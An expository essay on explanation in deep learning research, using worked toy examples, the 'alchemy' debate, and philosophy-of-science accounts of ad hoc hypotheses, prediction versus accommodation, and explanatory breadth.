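# Ad hoc explanations and broad theories in the science of deep learning

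## Surprising results in deep learning and two ways to explain them

Deep learning is the practice of training neural networks, which are large adjustable mathematical functions, on examples until they perform a task such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. Engineers have become very good at it, mostly by trial and error, and researchers have repeatedly found results that no available theory predicted. Some researchers devise an explanation for just the one surprising result. Others use the result to test a general theory of how networks train and why they work on new data, and they correct the theory if it fails. Researchers disagree about how much effort each approach deserves and which one produces understanding that others can reuse.

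### How a network trains

A shopper pays 5 coins for one apple and two pears and wants to know the price of each fruit. A very small model of the problem has two parameters, a guessed apple price and a guessed pear price. It predicts the bill by multiplying each guessed price by the number of that fruit bought and adding the results. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and in a neural network most of them are called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are, here the squared difference between the predicted bill and the real one. If both guesses are zero, the predicted bill is 0 and the loss is 25.

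Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, and each step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is initially −10 for the apple price and −20 for the pear price. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves the guesses to 0.5 and 1, which brings the predicted bill to 2.5 and reduces the loss to 6.25. Each further step halves the remaining error, and the guesses settle at 1 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step overshoots to a predicted bill of 10, and the second returns it to 0. The bill then keeps alternating between these two values, and at higher learning rates the swings grow.

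This model is overparameterised, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Prices of 5 and 0 also fit the receipt, and so do 3 and 1. All these pairs have zero training error, which is the error on the data used in training. They differ in test error, which is the error on data not used in training. If the real prices are 1 and 2, a basket of two apples and one pear costs 4. Guesses of 1 and 2 predict this correctly, while 5 and 0 predict 10. Good performance on data not used in training is called generalisation, and here it depends on which of the many perfect fits training reaches. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is the correct pair here. If apples cost 5 and pears were free, the receipt would be the same, and gradient descent would wrongly reach 1 and 2 again.

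Weight decay is an extra term in training that pulls the parameters towards zero. Plain gradient descent that starts at prices of 5 and 0 never moves, because the loss is already zero. With a little weight decay, the apple guess shrinks and the predicted bill drops below 5. The loss then pushes both guesses up, the pear guess twice as hard as the apple guess. As this continues, the pair moves slowly along the line of near-perfect fits and stops just short of 1 and 2.

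A real network has nonlinear steps between its layers of weights, starts from random values, and is much bigger. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained one with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. Without weight decay or artificial variation of the images, the network correctly labelled every training image and 85.75% of the test images. Turning on weight decay raised test accuracy only to 86.03%. The researchers then replaced the training labels with random ones and changed nothing else. The network again fitted all the training labels, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing gives.

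So the network was large enough to memorise the photographs, yet when trained on the real labels it also worked on new ones. Neither its size nor its perfect fit can explain this, because a plainer network with slightly more parameters also fitted the real training set perfectly but got only 52.39% of the test images right. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the data does so little harm.

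### Phenomena and edge cases

A deep learning phenomenon is a surprising behaviour of neural networks that researchers can isolate and study experimentally. The usage goes back to a 2019 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) quotes the workshop's call for papers, which sought "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets" that can be "isolated and analyzed". Under a stricter test on the workshop's own page, ICML's *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena*, contributors were to describe the behaviour quantitatively and then replicate or falsify it, which rules out a training run that fails once for reasons nobody can reproduce.

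Jeffares and van der Schaar call a phenomenon an edge case if it challenges expectations but seldom appears in practical training. The good test score of an oversized image classifier is a phenomenon but hardly an edge case, since practitioners train such classifiers all the time. The pair classify three well-known results as edge cases.

In double descent, a network's test error falls as the network grows, rises around the size at which it can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed this in a range of modern networks. Grokking is very late generalisation. In the best-known example, from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small network learning division modulo 97 was almost perfect on its training equations within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the equations held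 out from training. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that, when trained alone from its original starting weights, matches the full network's accuracy in no more steps.

### Why a fully visible process still surprises

A deep learning program can surprise the people who wrote it, even though they can log everything it does. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that the network's architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient at every step. Researchers write the equations that govern training, whereas astronomers have to infer equations of motion from observations. Simon, Kunin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to "complexity"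 rather than "opacity". Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly holds that theory and object match exactly, and that prediction is limited by how intelligible the systems are.

A one-line equation called the logistic map shows how this can happen. It takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) uses it as an illustration. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.530, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996. The rule is fully known, yet the only practical way to learn the result is to run it.

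Stein and Raidl trace the trouble in neural networks to three properties of training. The first is sensitivity to the starting weights. In an experiment they cite, a network trained successfully when its starting weights were drawn at random from one bell curve, but failed to train at all when they were drawn from another that differed in only one parameter. The second is feedback. Even in the fruit shop, the correction to the apple price depends on the current guess for pears, because both prices contribute to the same bill. In a network with a million weights, each correction depends on the current state of the whole network and changes the next correction to every other weight. The third is dependence on the training data, which in practice have no simple description.

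Researchers therefore lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to predict the general character of a training run without doing the full calculation, and to steer it. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this lack is permanent, since removing its causes would change how networks learn. Simon and colleagues expect a theory anyway. The two views are closer than they sound, because Simon and colleagues want to predict coarse quantities, such as the loss, rather than the path of each weight, and Stein and Raidl describe a case where this works. In the standard model of predators and prey, nobody can write a useful formula for the fate of each animal, but the sizes of the two populations follow equations that researchers can analyse.

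Jeffares and van der Schaar observe that a complete log of weights and gradients already "explains" every phenomenon, in the sense that it accounts exactly for what the network did. Such a log is nearly worthless, though, because it provides no general principle that would help with other networks. A useful explanation must leave out almost all of this detail, and the disagreement is over what to keep.

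### From "alchemy" to the present question

People complained that deep learning was poorly explained before any of these papers appeared, but Ali Rahimi of Google gave the complaint its slogan in December 2017. Accepting a test-of-time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's largest conference, he said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field had methods that worked but no good account of why.

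Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the word "alchemy" insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them: the telescope preceded optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because training wasn't guaranteed to converge, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. He compared choosing methods because they are easy to analyse to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He added that if Rahimi disliked the state of the theory, he should work on it.

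LeCun's history is a good answer to anyone who wants practice to wait for proofs, but a weaker one to Rahimi, who had not asked for that. In the week after the talk, Rahimi and his fellow prizewinner Benjamin Recht published a clarification, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), in which they wrote that "alchemy" was not an insult and that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, and they counted "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi described a teaching problem in which newcomers could not learn what experts knew because experts did not explain it through simple experiments and simple theorems.

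The addendum also corrects one of the talk's three examples of unexplained instability in training. A colleague found that a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, after which the program kept dividing by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was a software bug and revealed nothing about the algorithm. Anyone who had based a theory of training on that example would have been explaining the bug instead.

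Critics soon complained about bad explanations as well as missing ones. In an essay for ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt objected that machine learning papers often present speculation "in the guise of explanations", in terms too vague to be true or false, and that readers then take it as established. Rahimi and others tried to remedy this with the 2019 ICML workshop, whose page invited systematic tests of popular beliefs about training. But Nguyen, writing at Google DeepMind in 2026, still describes the field's experimentation as "alchemical" and notes that the predictions it can make mostly hold only in closely related settings.

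By then few people in the debate doubted that deep learning needed explaining, but they now disagreed about which explanations were worth the effort. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that edge cases rarely trouble practitioners, so researchers should use them to refine broad theories instead of solving them as isolated puzzles. Simon and colleagues argue that one such theory, a mathematical "mechanics" of the training process, is already taking shape. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI has to explain how training produces a model's behaviour, whereas current practice mostly patches the behaviour afterwards.

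All three positions favour breadth, but this advice is useful only to the extent that researchers can tell an ad hoc explanation from a broad theory while the work is still going on. This is hard because nearly every explanation of a surprising result comes after the result. Many also cover only a single setting, yet some of those turn out to be true and testable.

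## What makes an explanation ad hoc

A standard toy example from the philosophy of science, which Smid (2022) develops at length in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, shows what is wrong with ad hoc explanations. Suppose a theorist claims that all bread nourishes. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. The theorist now claims that all bread nourishes except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit that month. The amended theory agrees with every known fact, but we learn nothing from it about bread or the deaths.

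### Definitions from Popper, Lakatos and Leplin

Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, called a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and it "cannot be tested independently". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes this wording from a 1974 text. An independent test uses evidence other than the original difficulty. Popper objected that an ad hoc patch makes the theory it rescues less testable. Before the patch, any harmful loaf would refute the bread theory. Afterwards, loaves from one batch no longer can, and the patch adds no new prediction. Popper did not object in this way to patches that add predictions, because they give the theory more ways to fail.

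Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, judged whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members keep throughout, a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to fit the data, and a "positive heuristic", roughly a plan for making those adjustments. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, lists the three senses in which Lakatos called a hypothesis ad hoc:

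- It makes no new predictions.
- It makes new predictions, but nobody has confirmed them.
- It does not form an integral part of the programme's positive heuristic.

Requiring an explanation to make new predictions is close to Popper's test. It is much stricter to require that those predictions be confirmed, because every new hypothesis is then ad hoc until somebody has tested it successfully.

Jarrett Leplin proposed a longer definition in 1975. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, names its five conditions, all of which must hold at once. For a hypothesis that someone adds to a theory because of an experimental result, they are:

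- Experimental anomaly: the result is a problem for the theory alone, but not for the theory with the hypothesis added.
- Justification: the result is the only evidence for the hypothesis, which has no other applications and no independent theoretical support.
- Tentativeness: nobody has sufficient grounds to call the hypothesis true or to call it false.
- Consistency: the hypothesis is compatible with accepted theory and with the essential claims of the theory it rescues.
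- Non-fundamentality: the theory has other problems connected with this one, which together indicate that it is not fundamental, and a satisfactory solution to any of them must help to solve the rest.

Under Leplin's last condition, someone who calls a patch ad hoc suspects that it hides a deeper fault in the theory. Smid objects that the bread patch is plainly ad hoc, even though the bread theory has no other obvious problems.

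Leplin's definition is also awkward for deep learning, where researchers often disagree about which theory a surprising result challenges. Popper's definition is easier to apply. Popper calls a hypothesis ad hoc if it is introduced to explain one observation and has no independently testable consequences.

The definition needs to require that an independent test bear on the part of the hypothesis that explains the phenomenon. Otherwise, adding an unrelated testable claim would stop any hypothesis from counting as ad hoc. Votsis gives the example of the hypothesis that Zeus is sometimes angry and lights up the sky with thunderbolts whenever he is, which explains why the sky sometimes lights up. Suppose the hypothesis also includes the claim that objects near the earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 metres per second squared. The combined hypothesis then has a testable consequence,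 but that consequence has nothing to do with lightning, and the hypothesis explains lightning no better than before.

### Post hoc, narrow, false and simple explanations

People often use "ad hoc" as a general insult for explanations they distrust, and several different faults hide behind it.

A post hoc explanation is one proposed after the result is known. The colleague who traced Rahimi and Recht's training failure to a change in rounding gave a post hoc explanation, but it had an obvious test, which was to restore the old rounding and see whether the failure stopped. Post hoc explanations are normal in any science with surprising results, and only some of them are ad hoc.

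An explanation is narrow if it covers few settings. Smid's better explanation of the deaths in Pont-Saint-Esprit is that the bread contained ergot, a poisonous fungus that grows on grain. This explanation is very narrow because it covers only one village in one month, but it can be tested. An analyst can check the flour for ergot, and a doctor can check the survivors for symptoms of ergot poisoning. Historians still dispute the diagnosis, which would be hard to do if it had no testable consequences.

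Whether a hypothesis is ad hoc is separate from whether it is false. "All bread nourishes" is false, and one bad loaf is enough to refute it, but it isn't ad hoc because nobody invented it to escape a difficulty. The exemption for Pont-Saint-Esprit is ad hoc but true. As Smid points out, any acceptable theory has to agree that this bread did not nourish. An ad hoc hypothesis can therefore pass every test of whether it is true.

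Simplicity doesn't prevent an explanation from being ad hoc either. The Zeus hypothesis is about as simple as an explanation can be. Hooke's law, by contrast, has become more complicated over time. It holds that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and engineers have added that this fails beyond an elastic limit, which differs between materials and changes with fatigue. These additions are exceptions to a general rule, much like the exemption for the village, but an engineer can measure the elastic limit of a steel and use it to design a bridge.

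### The prime-number demonstration

Jeffares and van der Schaar made up an absurd explanation of both double descent and grokking to show how easily one can invent a story that fits a curve. They rounded the parameters of their networks and counted how many of the results were prime. For double descent they used networks of increasing size on MNIST-1D, a miniature benchmark, and for grokking they followed a network through training in the setting of Power and colleagues. They averaged the results over ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

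In both experiments the prime count closely tracked test performance, even though computing it requires no test labels. Jeffares and van der Schaar also offered a mock mechanism, in which training subtly favours prime-valued weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data. Someone who believed this might try to improve networks by controlling how many parameters are prime, an approach Jeffares and van der Schaar call a dead end.

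The explanation does rather well if judged only by its fit. It is quantitative, it holds up when averaged over repeated runs, and it covers two famous phenomena with one quantity, while many serious explanations cover only one of them.

The match arises because the prime count depends on the size and number of the weights. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a weight has to reach 1.5 before it rounds to 2, the smallest prime. In the grokking network, most weights start at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is a count of parameters. If n is 10,000, they start between −0.01 and 0.01, and all of them round to zero. Primes appear only later in training, when the weights grow and test accuracy is also rising. In the double descent experiment, the prime count also depends on the number of parameters, which the experimenter varies.

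Jeffares and van der Schaar therefore dismiss the prime count as the product of a confounder, parameter magnitude. A confounder is a third quantity that affects both the proposed cause and the observed effect. Magnitude certainly affects the prime count, but two curves rising together cannot show whether it also affects test accuracy.

Repeating the prime count with another ten seeds would not have exposed the mistake. Schindler discusses a thought experiment with the same structure, in which a creationist explains awkward fossils as God's playful writing in the rock. If the claim covers all fossils, every new fossil fits it, so the supporting evidence grows while the explanation remains just as bad.

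A better test changes the prime count without changing the network's behaviour. Many networks use a nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, one can multiply all the parameters that feed a layer by ten and divide the weights leading out of it by ten. The two changes cancel, so the network's predictions and test accuracy stay the same, but many of its parameters now round to different numbers. The number of primes therefore cannot be what makes the network generalise.

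Parameter magnitude would fail the same test, because the rescaling also changes the total size of the weights without changing any predictions. The explanation that large weights cause good test accuracy is therefore not much better than the prime-number theory. Jeffares and van der Schaar suspect that an explanation based on magnitude may offer little broader insight.

A more careful explanation would focus on the size of the weights at the start of training. This can affect which solution training finds and how long it takes, even though size alone does not determine how a finished network performs. Experimenters can change the starting size, and Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work in which greatly increasing it produced grokking on other kinds of data. Nobody has a comparable result for primes. To be useful, the explanation would still have to specify how the delay changes when an experimenter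 alters something that controls the weights, such as weight decay, and be right about runs that nobody has done yet.

### Fitting known data and predicting new data

Philosophers say a hypothesis accommodates data when it was built to fit them, and predicts data when it fits them even though they played no part in building it. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why the difference seems to matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now have the same hypothesis, supported by the same 99 tosses. Yet most people would bet on the second person's final guess, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

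It seems unlikely that the date of a hypothesis alone affects how well the data support it. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance tend to have other grounds for it. Colin Howson gave an example in which accommodation works well. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 30% are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it strongly.

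Hitchcock and Sober (2004) offer a way to reconcile the two cases in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means adjusting a hypothesis to accidents in the data that will not recur. The person at the urn adjusts one number to fit many draws, while the person reciting coin tosses adjusts 99 entries to fit 99 tosses and would have matched any sequence.

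One such guard is a statistical score, the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought it into philosophy in 1994 to explain why simpler and less ad hoc theories predict better, as *Simplicity and the Sub Family Problem for Model Selection* recounts. When the measurement noise follows a bell curve of known width, the score is, up to a constant that all hypotheses share:

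AIC = sum of (error ÷ noise)² + 2 × number of adjustable parameters

A lower score is better. In simple cases like the one below, each adjustable parameter fits some of the noise in the data, which lowers the first term by 1 on average. New measurements will have different noise, so the same parameter makes the fit to them worse by 1 on average. Adding 2 per parameter corrects for both effects, and the total estimates how poorly the fitted hypothesis would match the results if someone repeated the same runs.

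In this invented example, a researcher trains a network at five settings of weight decay and measures the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. The noise in each measurement is known to be 2,000 steps.

| Weight decay | Measured delay (steps) | Delay under hypothesis B (steps) | Error ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 10,000 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 18,000 | 20,000 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 38,000 | 40,000 | −1 |
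| 0.2 | 52,000 | 50,000 | +1 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Hypothesis A gives each run its own constant. It has five parameters and fits perfectly, so its AIC is 0 + 2 × 5 = 10. Under hypothesis B, the delay equals a constant c divided by the weight decay. The best value of c is 10,000, the squared errors add up to 4, and the AIC is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. Hypothesis B has the better AIC although it fits the data less well. With five noisy measurements and one adjustable parameter, the squared errors should add up to about 4 even if hypothesis B is exactly right.

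The larger difference appears when the researcher plans a sixth run, with weight decay at 0.125. Hypothesis B predicts a delay of about 80,000 steps. Hypothesis A predicts nothing and will need a sixth constant to fit whatever happens, which raises its AIC to 12. If the delay is 81,000 steps, hypothesis B's AIC barely changes. If it is 40,000, the AIC jumps to about 284 and hypothesis B would be rejected. No result of the sixth run could count against hypothesis A in this way, so no result could do much to support it.

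Forster and Sober themselves noticed a loophole in AIC. Suppose that, after seeing the data, someone proposes that the five delays are exactly 12,000, 18,000, 38,000, 52,000 and 100,000 steps. This version of hypothesis A has no errors, and it has no adjustable parameters because its author has already filled them in. Its AIC is therefore 0, which beats hypothesis B's. *Simplicity and the Sub Family Problem for Model Selection* traces the problem to the comparison itself, because trading fit against simplicity works only among hypotheses that one had a positive reason to consider independently of the current data. Nobody had a reason to consider those five numbers until the measurements came in.

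The same problem arises if the researcher tried forty formulas before settling on hypothesis B. AIC counts the parameters in the final formula but not the formulas tried before it, and readers of the published paper usually cannot see those either. This is partly why it matters whether a researcher really predicted a result. *State of the field* quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner's view that lying about this would be comparable to fabricating data. Testing the formula on a new run is easier than investigating the researcher's notebooks, because nobody can have tuned a formula to a measurement that did not yet exist.

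### The contraction hypothesis

A famous hypothesis in physics that was supposedly ad hoc turned out to be testable. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. They sent light along two perpendicular arms and looked for a change in the relative travel times as they rotated the apparatus, but they did not find the change that the ether theory predicted. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald separately proposed that a body moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. At the earth's orbital speed the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion, just enough to hide the effect.

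Popper used the contraction hypothesis as his example of a hypothesis that nobody could test independently. In 1959 Adolf Grünbaum replied that it had a consequence that could be tested independently. The earth's speed through the ether should change as it orbits the sun, and contraction alone would not hide the effect of that change in an apparatus with arms of unequal length. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had looked for the effect in 1932 and found nothing, which refuted the hypothesis in its original form. According to Schindler, Popper conceded the point but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity and therefore more ad hoc.

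So Popper's main example is not ad hoc by his own definition. Einstein still complained about ad hoc hypotheses of this kind, and Michelson found the idea "rather artificial". Schindler thinks they were objecting to something other than a lack of tests. Lorentz could make the contraction plausible only by assuming that the forces holding matter together behave like electrical forces as a body moves through the ether, and he admitted that there was "no reason" to assume this. In 1915 he wrote to Einstein, without appealing to any new experiment, that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had put more stress on this link to molecular forces.

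Schindler therefore proposes that a rescuing hypothesis is ad hoc when neither the theory it rescues nor accepted background theory gives a good reason to believe it. This definition fits what the physicists wrote better than Popper's does. It is less helpful in deep learning, which has so little accepted background theory that nearly every new hypothesis would count as ad hoc on a strict reading. Popper's question of whether anyone could find out that the hypothesis is wrong still separates good proposals from bad ones in a young field.

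### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed a similar explanation for Mercury, whose orbit was turning slightly faster than Newtonian calculations allowed. He suggested that there was unseen matter closer to the sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, often during eclipses, but never confirmed a discovery. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

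Neptune and Vulcan were both proposed post hoc to save Newton's theory. Each proposal gave astronomers a new object to look for, one that would have other effects, so neither was ad hoc in Popper's sense. Lakatos required confirmed predictions, and by that standard, oddly, the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc until 1846 and the Vulcan hypothesis always was, although the reasoning behind them was nearly identical. Schindler, following Leplin, reports that there is no evidence that astronomers of the time considered the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc, even before anyone had seen the planet.

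Vulcan is better described as a reasonable hypothesis that was false. The hypothesis would have become ad hoc if its defenders had responded to each failed search by claiming that the planet was smaller and darker than they had thought, until no telescope could be expected to find it.

### Whether a hypothesis can stop being ad hoc

Hunt (2012) goes too far in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* by arguing that the term "ad hoc" is meaningless. One reason Hunt gives is that scientists can declare a hypothesis no longer ad hoc once new data arrive. But new data can also remove the label "untested", which is still meaningful as long as one knows when it was applied.

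If "ad hoc" means "without confirmed predictions", an explanation stops being ad hoc after a single successful experiment, but if it means "without theoretical support", new theory is needed. Schindler's example of the second case is the quantisation of energy, which Max Planck reluctantly introduced to account for the radiation of hot bodies. Physicists then worked for decades on a theory that gave good reasons for it. The Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their masses, is a disputed case. Simon Friederich and colleagues argued that the discovery of the Higgs particle ended its ad hoc status. Schindler disagrees because the discovery explained none of the arbitrary features that physicists had complained about, such as the many particle masses they had to put in by hand.

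Under Popper's definition, a hypothesis strictly cannot stop being ad hoc unless it changes, because its consequences are the same from the beginning. Grünbaum showed that the contraction hypothesis had been testable all along. But if people revise a vague hypothesis so that it has independent consequences, the new version is not ad hoc, whether or not it passes the test. For example, suppose a defender of the prime-number story claimed that changing the number of prime weights always changes test accuracy. That hypothesis would not be ad hoc, but the rescaled network would show it to be false.

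## What makes a theory broad and its results reusable

An explanation can pass Popper's test and still be useless outside the setting it came from. Jeffares and van der Schaar prefer broad explanatory theories, which make claims about training or generalisation in many settings, including settings not used to build them. Nguyen takes this standard from physics, where the gravity we feel on the ground also keeps the Moon in orbit.

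### Scope, unification and what-if questions

The simplest measure of breadth is scope, the number of different systems a claim applies to, but scope is easy to inflate. Galileo's law is that the speed of a falling body grows in proportion to the time it has been falling. Boyle's law is that halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. Joining the two laws with "and" produces a statement that covers both falling bodies and gases. This statement has more scope than either law, but it doesn't help anyone understand gases better than Boyle's law alone does.

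Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, proposed a measure that excludes this trick. He argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that we have to accept without explanation. His main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From it, physicists can derive the relation between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, how fast gases diffuse and, within limits, how much heat it takes to warm them. The theory therefore replaces three unexplained facts with one, whereas deriving only the first would have swapped one unexplained fact for another. The same laws of mechanics also account for the orbits of the planets.

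Friedman needed a way to count facts, since anyone can turn four laws into one by writing "and" between them. He counted statements that people can have separate grounds for accepting. Experiments on gases give us no reason to believe Galileo's law, so a gas law joined to Galileo's law still counts as two statements. Friedman admitted that he had nothing very illuminating to say about what makes grounds separate. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, kept Friedman's aim but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. On this view, a theory unifies a subject if scientists can derive many conclusions by repeating a few patterns.

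Kitcher also discusses an old puzzle about irrelevant causes. A magician casts a spell over some table salt, and the salt dissolves in water. All salt under the spell dissolves in water, so one can deduce the result from a true generalisation, but the spell explains nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), the philosopher James Woodward requires an explanation to let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The spell fails this test because the salt would have dissolved without it. The prime-number theory also fails it, because rescaling a network changes the number of primes but not the test accuracy.

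Explanations can also meet Woodward's test to different degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward's *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* contrasts deep explanations, such as Newton's account of the tides, with shallow ones, such as that a car sped up because Mary pressed the gas pedal. An explanation is deeper if we can use it to answer more what-if questions about the same result. With Galileo's law we can work out how fast a stone will be moving after two seconds instead of one. With Newton's law of gravitation we can also work out what would happen if the earth were heavier or the stone much higher up. At a height of one earth radius, the stone would be twice as far from the earth's centre as it is at the surface, so it would accelerate a quarter as fast, at about 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 9.8.

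An explanation can have broad scope without being deep, and the reverse. Suppose the invented formula from the weight decay example, in which the delay before generalisation equals a constant divided by the weight decay, held in twenty kinds of network instead of one. Its scope would be twenty times larger, but we would know no more about what the delay in the original network depends on. If each kind of network needed its own measured constant, we would also have twenty unexplained numbers, so there would be little unification either. Conversely, an explanation of exactly how the delay in one small network depends on weight decay, learning rate, starting weights and the amount of data would be deep but narrow.

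Hitchcock and Woodward hold that scope alone adds nothing to the depth of an explanation. That seems right if the aim is to understand one result, but an engineer with a new kind of network cares a great deal about scope. An engineer who wants to change a familiar network has more use for answers about what would happen if parts of it were different.

### Too much detail and too little

Woodward's test does not rule out the complete record of a training run as an explanation, although such a record is nearly useless for understanding other networks. Anyone who has the record and the program can change a weight, run the program again and see what happens. They can answer every what-if question about the run this way, although each one requires another full run. The philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake have objected on these grounds that Woodward would always have to prefer the most detailed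 explanation.

The fruit-shop model suggests a reply. Its complete record lists two guessed prices at every step, but the error in the predicted bill follows a much shorter rule:

new error = old error × (1 − 10 × learning rate)

The 10 is the product of 2, which comes from squaring the error, and 5, which comes from the one apple and two pears on the receipt (1² + 2² = 5). We can now answer many what-if questions without running anything. For example, at a learning rate of 0.1 the error vanishes in one step, and at 0.15 it halves and changes sign at every step. The guessed prices affect future errors only through the bill they predict. Guesses of 2.5 for an apple and 0 for a pear lead to the same future errors as guesses of 0.5 and 1, because both pairs predict a bill of 2.5.

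Philosophers say in such cases that the coarse quantity screens off the fine detail. Once we know the error in the bill, knowing the two prices doesn't improve our forecast of the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of temperature and pressure, which approximately screen off the motions of individual molecules. Simon and colleagues make the same point when they remark that a map at full resolution would be as big as the world. But what to leave out depends on the question. In the fruit shop, the rule for the error doesn't help predict test error, because that depends on which pair of prices training reaches.

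Simplicity bias, the claim that neural networks favour simple functions, is at the other extreme. A function here is the rule that connects a network's inputs to its outputs. Many researchers believe some version of this claim. It applies to every network and might explain why oversized networks work well on new data, but nobody can test it without defining "simple".

Even the fruit shop allows two reasonable definitions of simplicity. Prices of 1 and 2 are simpler than 5 and 0 if simplicity means a smaller sum of squares (5 versus 25), but 5 and 0 are simpler if it means fewer nonzero prices. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches 1 and 2, so the claim that it favours simple solutions is true only under the first definition, and someone who chose the definition after seeing the result could always make the claim true.

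Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem. Candidate measures of simplicity include the length of the shortest program that computes the function, the size of the smallest circuit that does so, and the size of the weights. So far, researchers have made the idea exact only in very specific settings, such as deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear steps between them. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that, under certain starting conditions, such a network learns stronger patterns connecting inputs to outputs before weaker ones.

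Biderman and colleagues describe two more precise versions of simplicity bias. In distributional simplicity bias, a network first learns the average of each category, then how pairs of input features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Similarly, very early in training, a language model's predictions reflect how common each word is, then which pairs of words are common, then which triples. In spectral bias, a network learns functions that change slowly with the input before functions that change quickly. The first concerns statistics of the data and the second concerns the shape of the learned function, so neither is a more general form of the other. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may actually favour whatever patterns are most common in their training data, and that natural data contain many patterns that are simple in both senses.

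Biderman and colleagues also give a case that any good version of simplicity bias should cover. OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, so its early predictions look like flattened versions of the final one. This sounds like simplicity bias, but they find it unclear which version it is an example of, or whether anyone could have predicted it. The loose version fits OpenFold only because it would have fitted almost any result. The precise versions cover fewer cases, but an experiment could show that they are wrong.

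### Two proposed standards from 2026

Biderman and colleagues take their standards from Thomas Kuhn, who listed five characteristics of a good scientific theory in *The Essential Tension* (1977). Such a theory is accurate, consistent (both with itself and with accepted theories in other areas), wide in scope, simple and fruitful. A theory is wide in scope if it has consequences beyond the observations it was designed to explain. It is simple if it relies on few independent assumptions, which is close to Friedman's idea, and fruitful if it leads people to new phenomena or to connections they had missed.

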